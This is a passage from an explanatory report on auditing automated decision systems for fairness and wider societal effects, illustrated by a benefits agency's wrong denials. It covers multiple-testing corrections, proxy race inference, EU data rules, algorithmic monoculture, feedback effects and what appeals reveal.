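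The agency therefore has to decide which error matters most. Roy and colleagues did this for three hospital tools by asking what staff do with each score. For sepsis alerts, they chose the rate of missed cases, because patients can die when an alert comes late. For predictions of death in hospital, they chose calibration, because doctors use the probability itself when they discuss care with families. For the claims agency, the error rate among eligible claimants comes closest to measuring the harm of people not getting money they are entitled to.

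How large a gap appears also depends on whether an operator compares approval rates or denial rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. Approval rates of 85% and 70% would pass because their ratio is 0.82, but the denial rates are 15% and 30%, so one group is denied twice as often as the other.

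The agency can calculate approval rates from the decisions and each claimant's group, without reviewing claims to get outcome labels. With 20,000 minority-language claims a month, it can estimate that segment's approval rate to within half a percentage point. It needs labels for a sample of denials to estimate the wrong-denial rate. To estimate the error rate among eligible claimants, it also needs labels for a sample of approvals, because that rate depends on how many claims were payable.

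A lender that has labels only for the applicants it accepted can't measure how often it refuses people who would repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that the gap between groups on this measure is then always zero, because nobody in the data was refused. Predicting the missing labels introduces a different bias. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of one group and 10% of another, and its predictions overstate the share of refused applicants who would repay by 5 points in both. The estimated share of all applicants who would repay is then 2 points too high in the first group and 0.5 points too high in the second, so the estimated gap between the groups is off by 1.5 points even though the predictions are equally inaccurate for both.

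### When the total misleads

Suppose the agency takes claims online and on paper, and most paper filers then switch to filing online.

| Segment | Wrong-denial rate before | Share of denials before | Wrong-denial rate after | Share of denials after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online claims | 2% | 50% | 3% | 90% |
| Paper claims | 10% | 50% | 11% | 10% |
| All | 6% | | 3.8% | |

Decisions got worse in both segments, yet the overall error rate fell by more than a third because the mix shifted towards the segment with the lower error rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of the shift, the agency can apply the new error rates to the old mix, which gives 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 11% = 7%. Worse decisions raised the overall error rate by one percentage point, and the change in mix lowered it by 3.2 points.

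The same effect can distort a comparison between two groups. If minority-language claimants mostly file at a badly run branch office, the overall error rate on their claims will be higher even if each branch treats both language groups alike. Adjusting for the branch would help the agency find the cause, but it should publish the unadjusted figure too, because the claimants at that branch still lose their money.

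### When group membership is missing

The agency's claim form probably records language, age and region, but not ethnicity. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but they generally may not collect applicants' race for credit other than mortgages, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). US regulators have therefore inferred race from names and addresses, most prominently in car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers also contemplate such inference.

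For each race, the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's population who live in the area. It then scales the results to add up to 1. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each race, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other.

Even an accurate proxy can substantially distort a gap. Suppose clerks have checked 10,000 denials, 1,000 of them for members of an ethnic minority. Of those 1,000 denials, 12% were wrong, compared with 4% of the other 9,000, so the true gap is 8 points. A proxy correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 minority claimants but also places 450 majority claimants in the minority group, so it is right for 93.5% of people. If errors are spread evenly within each true group, the wrong-denial rates for the groups assigned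 by the proxy are 9.1% and 4.2%, and the measured gap is only 4.9 points.

The proxy can also exaggerate the gap, because it relies on addresses. Suppose wrong denials are concentrated in minority neighbourhoods. Among the claimants the proxy places in the minority group, the system wrongly denied 14% of those who are actually in the minority and 12% of those who are in the majority. The true overall rates are still 12% and 4%, a gap of 8 points, but the measured gap is now 9.7 points.

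Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums. The premiums varied only by ZIP code, so they depended more on address than most decisions would. Still, the agency could not tell from the proxy data alone whether its own estimate of the gap was too large or too small. Xin and colleagues cite a finding by Kallus and colleagues that proxies can generally establish only a range for the gap.

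Operators often have group data for only some people. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some of the race and sex labels in US census survey data, then checked whether an audit still recommended the same method for reducing gaps. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also drew a different sample. Without that second figure, a reader would attribute the 37.3% to missing data, when it could be ordinary noise.

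This result doesn't show that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar hid them only from the methods under comparison and used the full set to measure the gaps. An agency with missing labels couldn't measure the gaps that way. Tomar proposes nine items that an audit should report, grouped here by question.

| Question | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every method considered; the rule for choosing between them; any methods that give identical predictions |
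| How much of the result is noise? | The same figure from a rerun with all labels; how many people's groups are known and unknown; whether some groups lack labels more often |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of features; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is, and how often it changes |

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, already requires some of these items, including the number of people whose group is unknown.

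### Small segments

If the agency finds no significant difference for a small segment, it may simply have too few cases. Roy and colleagues address this by calculating the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is a typical rate, set at 30%, and n is the number of relevant cases in the smallest group. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a test at the 5% level. For missed diagnoses, only patients who have the disease are relevant. With 100 of them in the smallest group, the smallest detectable gap is 18 percentage points.

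The audit covered 16 simulated disease tasks with 12,000 patients each, and 15 features such as income, race and insurance. For 12 of the 15 features, the observed gap was smaller than the smallest detectable one. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not significant for any disease. Because the smallest detectable gap between age groups was 33 points, this result doesn't rule out that the model treats them differently.

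The formula is only a rough guide. It gave a minimum detectable gap of 20 points between language groups, but the observed gap averaged 14 points and was still significant for all 16 diseases. Even so, an agency that printed this minimum beside each result would make it much harder for readers to mistake a lack of data for equal treatment.

### Testing many segments

Combining features makes small segments smaller and much more numerous. Two language groups, five age bands, ten regions and two sexes give 200 combinations. The clerks' 5,000 monthly reviews would cover an average of 25 denials per combination, and at the normal error rate one of those 25 would be wrong. In Roy and colleagues' audit, the largest average gap, 70 points, was for combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest of these groups had about three relevant patients. They reported the gap without testing it.

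If the agency tests 200 segments at the 5% level and none differs from the rest, it should expect about ten false alarms. Repeating the tests every month would give about 120 a year.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each segment would need a p-value below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the chance of any false alarm across the whole set would be at most 5%. But the agency would need about 2.6 times as many reviews per segment to keep the same chance of detecting a given gap.

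The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05 / 200, and flags every segment up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.00075 | Yes |
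| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | No |

If no later segment meets its limit, the correction flags four segments, whereas Bonferroni's would flag one. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the correction's flags are false on average. That rate is acceptable for an internal list of segments to investigate, where a false flag wastes a few hours. A regulator should probably use Bonferroni's stricter limit before publicly accusing a vendor of discrimination.

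### Pooling small groups

The agency can reduce the number of tests by merging similar segments or combining several months of reviews. Merging segments can hide the people the agency most needs to find, for example if an "other languages" category averages one badly served group with five well-served ones. Leaving small groups out is worse, but the rules for New York's law let auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The agency's minority-language segment makes up exactly 2% of claims, so it would narrowly avoid exclusion under that rule.

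Partial pooling keeps the segments separate but pulls each estimate towards the overall rate:

estimate = (w + K × overall rate) / (n + K)

where w is the number of wrong denials among n reviews and K controls the strength of the pull. Suppose K is 100 and the overall rate is 4%. A segment with 3 wrong denials in 25 reviews has a raw rate of 12% and an estimate of 5.6%. With 30 in 250, the raw rate is the same but the estimate is 9.7%, because there is more evidence behind it. Analysts can choose K from how much the segments really differ. The agency can use these estimates to decide where to send reviewers next, but a low estimate for a tiny segment mostly reflects everyone else's results.

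### Searching for badly served segments

Fixed categories can also miss an error that affects only a group they don't isolate, such as claimants under 23. Complaints may point to such a group, and software can look for one automatically. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing to do this. The program sorts cases by a feature such as age, then keeps a running total of each case's error minus the average error. The total stays near zero if errors are unrelated to age, but if they are larger below 23, it rises until that age and then falls, so the peak marks the boundary. The program splits the cases at the clearest difference and searches again within each part, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

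In simulations with 500 cases, the search detected a badly served minority of 100 in 91% of data sets, but a minority of 50 in only 32%. When there was no real difference between segments, it gave a false alarm in fewer than 5%. In the same tests, an older program, SliceLine, found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it flagged a segment in 94% of data sets that contained 100 cases and no real difference.

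Correlated features can mislead the search. In one simulation, a scoring model marked down essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree identified the topic in only 66% of data sets. Similarly, a search of the agency's denials might point to the minority language when the cause is a faulty scanner in the branch that handles most of those claims. The agency should confirm any segment it finds on new cases, because a search through old ones will favour segments that look bad by chance.

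A search can also work without group data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to give students risk scores. The data covered more than 250,000 students. Without demographic labels, the tool highlighted disparities between students with a non-European migration background and other students. Those disparities were already known, so the researchers could interpret the tool's results. An agency that finds an unexplained cluster of denials would still need to learn who the claimants are.

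### Monitoring gaps over time

Once the agency has chosen its segments, it can track the gap between them with a cumulative-sum chart, as it does the overall error rate. Roy and colleagues did this in their clinical study of July 2026, recalculating the gap between two insurance groups after every 1,200 simulated patients. Most of the changes their chart missed came from a single simulated cohort.

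Setting each threshold according to how much the gap varied before the change gave the cohort with the noisiest gap the highest threshold. Narla's chart avoids this by adding up only the amount by which the gap in approval rates exceeds a fixed limit of 10 points plus one point of slack. With a fixed limit, though, the chart would ignore a gap that grows from 1 point to 9. Narla tested the chart only on a simulated shift.

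Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that update an estimate of the gap, with error bounds, after every decision. Each update took less than a millisecond in their examples, which included a bank that grants loans. Pointwise bounds hold with a stated probability at any one moment chosen in advance. Uniform bounds are wider but hold with that probability at all moments together, so staff can check the estimate whenever they like.

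Labels for wrong denials take weeks to arrive, which is a bigger obstacle for the agency than the monitors' speed. The monitors are most practical for approval rates, which the agency knows at once. They also assume that the system's underlying probabilities stay fixed. Because the estimate is an average since launch, it reacts slowly to a new gap, so the agency should start a new estimate with each model version.

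### Audits with limited access

An outside auditor may be able to submit cases to a system but not see its records. Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed an audit for this situation that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The auditor sets a tolerance, here a gap of 5 points, and submits cases one at a time. After each answer, the auditor calculates

Λ = log(best fit with a gap above 5 points / best fit with a gap of at most 5 points)

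where "best fit" is the highest probability that any such pair of group rates gives to the answers so far. The auditor reports a violation when Λ reaches 2.77 and compliance when it falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, or before the available cases run out, the audit is inconclusive. They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict high incomes, with men and women as the groups.

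| Measure | True gap | Average cases used | Correct result | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Positive predictions | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Positive predictions among true high earners | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Positive predictions among true high earners | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

An early-stopping audit can prove large gaps between segments quickly, but it often fails to reach a result when the gap is close to the tolerance. A fixed test that used all the available cases gave the right answer in at least 95% of runs. A company could therefore present an inconclusive early-stopping audit as showing no violation when a larger sample would have revealed one.

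Access to the model's raw scores reduced the average number of cases needed to detect the 9.2-point gap from 2,349 to 708. However, the auditor then tests for a gap in scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions, and for true high earners the extra access did not consistently reduce the number of cases needed. The auditors also had plenty of cases with known sex and income. To audit the claims agency, they would need claims with known right answers, and they would still miss a fault in the scanner if they submitted the claims as clean data.

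### Closing a gap can make decisions worse

A common way to narrow the gap in errors between groups is to give each group its own decision threshold. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, this narrowed the gap in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's scores made the probabilities more accurate in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19, so better calibration is not evidence that errors are more equal across groups.

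A narrower gap may also mean worse decisions for everyone. In Tomar's tests, group thresholds reduced the gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell by as much. Part of that loss arose because the method aimed for balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally and fell by only 5.7 points overall. The claims agency could likewise equalise its error rates by wrongly denying more majority-language claims. It should publish each segment's error rate before and after a repair, as well as the gap.

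Narla tried group thresholds on data from lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. They reduced the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. In each of the other five large-gap cases, the thresholds reduced the gap once Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. An agency with a small gap might do better to leave its thresholds alone and keep measuring. Group thresholds also require the agency to know every claimant's group when it decides the claim, and treating people differently on that basis may be unlawful.

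### Collecting sensitive data under EU law

EU data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data. The annotated *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these categories, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age, sex and region are not on the list, so the agency can compare those segments under the ordinary rules. A regulator might still object if the agency used language or surnames to infer ethnic origin.

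Until this year, the EU's AI Act gave only developers of high-risk systems a legal basis to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which extends that legal basis to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. The processing must be "strictly necessary" to deal with possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. *Digital omnibus on AI the trilogue deal is done* (2026) describes the extension to deployers as limited to narrowly defined high-impact scenarios, but the final wording would probably cover a benefits agency that suspects its system wrongly denies more claims from one ethnic group.

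Six conditions apply.

| Condition | Likely consequence for the agency |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | It has to consider comparisons by language or region first |
| Limits on re-use, and strong security such as pseudonyms | It stores ethnicity under a code, apart from the claim file |
| Access only for authorised people, with a record of it | Clerks who decide claims don't see it |
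| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | An outside auditor may have to work from totals |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It can keep its totals after a repair, but not each person's ethnicity |
| Written reasons why the processing was necessary | It records why language or region was not enough |

The ban on access by others is hard to reconcile with independent audits, and the deletion rule makes long-term monitoring harder. If a gap returns a year after a repair, the agency might have to justify collecting the data again. The new basis also does not require deployers to look for bias. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027 or later.

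The argument for collecting sensitive data is that an agency can't reliably measure a gap between groups it can't identify. The regulation's preamble calls bias detection a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, accepts that bias detection matters but argues that it shouldn't make highly sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The legal news site Mondaq reports that when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities supported its practical aims but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights.

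The objection is strongest against a register of every claimant's ethnicity, which the agency doesn't need. It has labels for only the 5,000 denials that clerks review each month, so it could ask only those claimants for their ethnicity, after the decision, and not the other 995,000. Some people will decline to answer, and they may be the ones with most reason to distrust the agency. Clerks will have checked their denials too, so the agency can at least publish the wrong-denial rate among those who didn't answer.

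## Looking for effects on whole populations

A population effect is visible only across many people or many deployers, so a deployer could miss one even after recording every decision, finding the right answer to each and comparing every segment. For example, several deployers may make the same errors, people may change their behaviour in response to a system, or a harm may be too small or too distant to show up in any one case.

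### Shared errors

Suppose 100,000 people apply to the same five lenders, and each lender refuses 20% of them. If the lenders decide independently, all five refuse the same person in about 32 cases (0.2⁵ × 100,000). If all five run the same model on the same data, they refuse the same 20,000 people. Each lender's refusal rate is 20% either way, and its error rate and calibration can be the same too, so no lender could tell from its own records which case applies.

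Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms. When this gives the same people the same result everywhere, it is called outcome homogenisation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal account, published in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. The paper also cites findings that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so whether an applicant gets a loan can depend on which model the lenders happen to buy.

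A single deployer can create the same problem by replacing many clerks with one model. Suppose the claims agency wrongly denies 6,000 people in a month, and they all apply again with the same documents. Clerks who are right 90% of the time and decide independently would deny about 600 of them again, while an unchanged model with a fixed rule would deny all 6,000.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position recommends or rejects them based on their results. Pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so different employers' models often use the same data. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same model.

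Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with an independent baseline, which is how often the same positions would all reject a set of unrelated applicants, one for each position. The observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide, the models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, they would reject about 3% of people from all four positions (0.418⁴) and less than 0.02% from all ten (0.418¹⁰).

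In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which probably used a mix of screening methods. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected matched the baseline. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, so even unconnected employers would often reject the same ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the shared vendor.

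The researchers could, however, rerun the models. They put 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply everywhere. In a simulation limited to models that shared applicants with those a person had actually faced, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

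### Whether fewer people succeed

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. If two firms have one job each and three people apply, one person misses out however the firms rank them. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. With different rankings, someone else may miss out.

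Kim and colleagues found support for both sides when they simulated hiring with real résumés. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but when each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. In another simulation, 30 firms with one job each chose from 60 applicants. When the firms all used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the favourites received several offers and could choose.

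Hedden and Raghavan's argument works best where the number of places is fixed. A benefits agency has no fixed number of valid claims, and a lender can often take one more customer who meets its standard, so in those fields a shared error can reduce the total number of people accepted. Hedden and Raghavan find it a more convincing objection that a shared algorithm loses the information several different ones would have combined and tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate.

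### How similar language models are

Deployers that buy from different vendors may still share errors if the vendors build on similar language models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. These models are old, but newer ones also share many errors when they act as automated reviewers.

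Models also write similar text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models' answers to open-ended requests were, on average, 71% to 82% similar in meaning. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models in 13 languages and found that their answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. Two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.857, and two from different models 0.750, so switching models adds some variety. Similar text is weaker evidence of monoculture than shared errors, because two good answers to the same question ought to resemble each other.

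### Feedback

Prediction is performative when the use of a model changes the population that the model makes predictions about. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise once people have responded to it, the model's performative risk, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* defines it, is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on a case. A test on old cases averages over the wrong population.

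Some people respond deliberately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because the hospital gives extra follow-up care to patients its model rates as high-risk. Similarly, advice websites might tell people applying to the claims agency not to declare a second address because its system denies claims that list one. A second address would then become less useful as a warning flag, and the denials would fall mainly on people who still declared one.

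Operators usually deal with such changes by retraining on the latest data. If people respond only mildly to each new model, repeated retraining settles on a model that best fits the population it has produced. That result assumes that the operator learns everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how retraining can fail when a lender learns only whether the people it accepted repaid.

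In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants (group A) and 1 for the other 10% (group B). The model predicts repayment with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. θ can't be negative, and its upper limit in the table is 5.

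| θ | Predicted repayment, group A | Predicted repayment, group B | Lender accepts | Loss, all applicants | Loss, accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Everyone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | Group B | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Group B | 4.51 | 0.007 |

If the lender had everyone's outcomes, retraining would choose θ = 0. But a lender that starts with any θ above zero sees outcomes only for group B, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes θ to its limit. The lender ends up almost certain that group A won't repay, although nobody in group A has ever defaulted. Meanwhile, its measured loss falls almost to zero.

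Nobody in this example changes their behaviour, so the missing labels do all the damage. Valdrighi and colleagues add a response from the population in a simulation of lending. After each round, an applicant's credit score changes by

ε × (α − 0.5) × predicted probability of repayment

where α is the true probability of repayment and ε sets the strength of the response. An applicant with a true probability of 60% gains 4.5 times as much from a prediction of 90% as from one of 20%. People whom the model underrates therefore fall behind, and the next model sees their lower scores.

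Over 400 rounds, models trained only on accepted applicants ended further from the stable point than models trained with a method that gives each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and guards against the worst value in that range. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped. To set the ranges, a lender has to know how much the probability of repayment can differ between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues tried estimating this from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so randomised exceptions are useful here too.

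### Small harms and shifted burdens

Suppose the claims agency adds questions to its form to help the system, and the form now takes each claimant 12 minutes longer to complete. No decision is wrong, and few people would complain about 12 minutes. Across a million claims a month, though, the extra time adds up to 200,000 hours, the working time of 1,250 full-time staff. The agency would need only about 520 staff to check every claim by hand.

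Other costs fall on organisations outside the system. If a quarter of the 6,000 wrongly denied claimants each needed 90 minutes of help from an advice centre, the centres would need 14 more full-time advisers. The agency's budget would include the savings on clerks but not the cost of these advisers.

Participants in NIST's workshops found such effects hard to define. Rao and colleagues report that one participant asked "how to define impact?" and another thought finance had better-developed indicators of harm than other sectors. They also cite Paeth and colleagues, who question how incident reports can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them.

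Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract," one participant said. If the five lenders each ran a copy of the same model, the developer and the lenders might not know that all five were using it.

### Study designs

| Method | What it can identify | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across deployers | Whether the same people fail everywhere more often than chance predicts | People who really are unsuitable; records that nobody can link |
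| A group kept outside the system | The system's effect on the people it handles | Spillover onto the group outside |
| Staggered introduction | Changes that follow the system from place to place | Places that were already changing differently |
| Randomisation by region | The total effect on a region, including spillover within it | Too few regions; effects that cross their borders |
| Summaries of usage | What people use a system for, and how that changes | Effects outside the system; uses too rare to report |

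### Comparing deployers

The five lenders could look for shared refusals by giving a regulator their decisions under a common code for each applicant. But a high rate of shared refusals doesn't prove that they share a model. Suppose 10% of applicants have no income, and each lender independently refuses 90% of them and 12.2% of everyone else. Each lender then refuses 20% of applicants overall. All five would refuse the same 5.9% of applicants, almost 200 times the 0.032% expected if each lender refused 20% of applicants at random.

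Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same problem in measurements of language models. Models may agree simply because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. For 72 models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions, adjusting for each question's difficulty removed most of the excess agreement and turned some of it slightly negative.

The adjustment can also hide real monoculture, because analysts infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. In another test, a set of closely related models seemed to have unrelated errors until Jo and colleagues added different kinds of model to the comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Analysts should therefore explain their choice of baseline and report results under several. For the lenders, that would mean publishing the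 shared refusal rate with and without an adjustment for income.

Pooling deployers' records can hide problems too. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The figures cover only people who reported their race.

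### Groups outside the system and spillover

To measure the system's effect on rent arrears, the claims agency could send a random group of claimants to clerks, follow everyone for a year and compare the two groups. This comparison fails if the system also affects the claimants sent to clerks. Suppose 5% of claimants would fall into arrears if the system didn't exist, but 7% of those it handles do. Those in arrears use up the city's emergency rent fund, so arrears in the clerks' group rise to 6%. The comparison then gives an effect of one percentage point, when the true effect is two.

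Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and a random half of them use an AI tool to write their applications. The users get 60 of the jobs and the others get 40, so the tool seems to raise the chance of a job from 8% to 12%. But if everyone used it, there would still be only 100 jobs, and the average chance would be 10%, the same as if nobody used it.

The agency can measure spillover directly by varying the system's reach between regions. It would randomly assign some regions to have no system and others to have the system handle a random half of claimants, with clerks handling the rest. Any difference between the clerks' claimants in those regions and claimants in the regions without the system is spillover.

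### Staggered introduction

An agency that introduces a system region by region can compare regions that have it with regions still waiting. Suppose arrears rise from 5.0% to 6.5% in North after the system starts, and from 5.0% to 5.8% in South, which is still waiting. The estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 percentage points. This is right only if arrears in North would also have risen by 0.8 points without the system. If the agency started in North because a large employer there was about to close, the estimate would include the effect of the closure. Choosing the order of regions at random makes such a coincidence less likely.

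The comparison ends when the last region adopts the system, which may be too early to detect slow effects such as feedback from retraining. People may also react before the system reaches their region, for example by rushing to file their claims.

If everyone gets a system at once, researchers can only compare people's behaviour before and after its release. Spiro did this to test whether language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting site. He compared the group's forecasts on 179 questions before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when more information comes in. After he allowed for that, the remaining shift was indistinguishable from zero. However, this is weak evidence that the models had no influence, because the test had only a 23%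 chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

### Randomising by region

If the agency assigns whole regions to the system by lot, a comparison between regions includes any spillover within them, such as the empty rent fund. The cost is a large loss of precision, because people in the same region share a housing market and an economy. With m people in each region, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

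1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in arrears that lies between regions. Suppose the agency follows 2,500 claimants in each of 40 districts and ρ is 0.01. The factor is 26, so the 100,000 claimants provide about as much information as 3,850 independent ones. With arrears near 5%, the smallest effect that the agency has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.0 points. If it could assign each claimant separately, that figure would be 0.4.

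Following more claimants in the same 40 districts would barely reduce the smallest detectable effect, but using four times as many districts would halve it. A national market such as hiring may have no regions separate enough to compare, because applicants and employers cross every regional border.

### Summaries of usage

Companies that host AI systems can look for patterns in how people use them. Anthropic's Clio has a language model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only the groups above a minimum size. Such a tool could show, for instance, that far more people than usual are asking a chatbot how to appeal a housing denial. That would be an early sign of trouble from a source outside the housing agency, but it wouldn't show whether the denials were wrong.

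Rao and colleagues quote several limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. Researchers can't use chat data to observe a system's full effects on society directly or to be sure what users intend, and patterns among one company's users may not hold elsewhere. The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a group had to include at least 1,000 people to be reported, a harmful use by 300 would not appear in the summary.

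### Who should measure

One objection is that a deployer can't reasonably be asked to measure effects on society. A lender has no right to see its competitors' refusals, and an agency that runs one office can't randomise across a country's regions. Rao and colleagues left societal indicators and economic trends out of their definition of monitoring to keep their survey manageable. Participants asked them who should do the monitoring, and the survey lists this as an open question.

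The objection is right about measurement, but deployers still control information and choices that any such study needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists a system's downstream uses and wider social and economic setting among the things an organisation should consider when planning for risk. The claims agency could, at little cost, randomise the order of its regions, record which vendor's model made each decision, and give a regulator coded outcomes to link with other records.

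Vendors are better placed to find shared errors, since only pymetrics held results for the same applicants at many employers. In the US, larger employers file yearly reports on the make-up of their workforce, but these are too aggregated to link one person's rejections across employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, or look for longer job searches in national labour surveys. They also want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act for very large online platforms, because findings like theirs may discourage companies from sharing data voluntarily. Open-weight models have no vendor database to request, so a regulator would first have to require deployers to declare which model they run.

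## Tracing harm through complaints, appeals and incidents

Complaints and appeals can reveal harm that a deployer's own monitoring missed. A claimant knows what the payslip said and whether the rent got paid. But a wrong denial reaches the claims agency this way only if the claimant notices it, attributes it to a mistake, knows where to object and thinks objecting is worth the trouble. Some of June's 6,000 wrong denials might therefore never lead to a complaint or appeal.

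| Step | Claimants left | What stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly denies the claim | 6,000 | |
| The claimant notices | 5,400 | The letter goes to an old address, or they can't read it |
| The claimant suspects a mistake | 3,000 | They assume that they don't qualify |
| The claimant knows where to object | 2,000 | The letter mentions the appeal panel only on its third page |
| The claimant thinks it worthwhile | 1,200 | They can't wait 90 days, or the sum is small |

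Another 1,800 claimants appeal although the system was right to deny them. The panel hears 3,000 appeals in total and, because it is always right in this example, reverses the denial in 1,200 of them, or 40%.

### What the reversal rate means

As with May's appeals, the reversal rate (40%) is far above the true error rate (4%). Counting only the reversals gives 1,200 wrong denials, a fifth of the true total, because the other 4,800 are never discovered.

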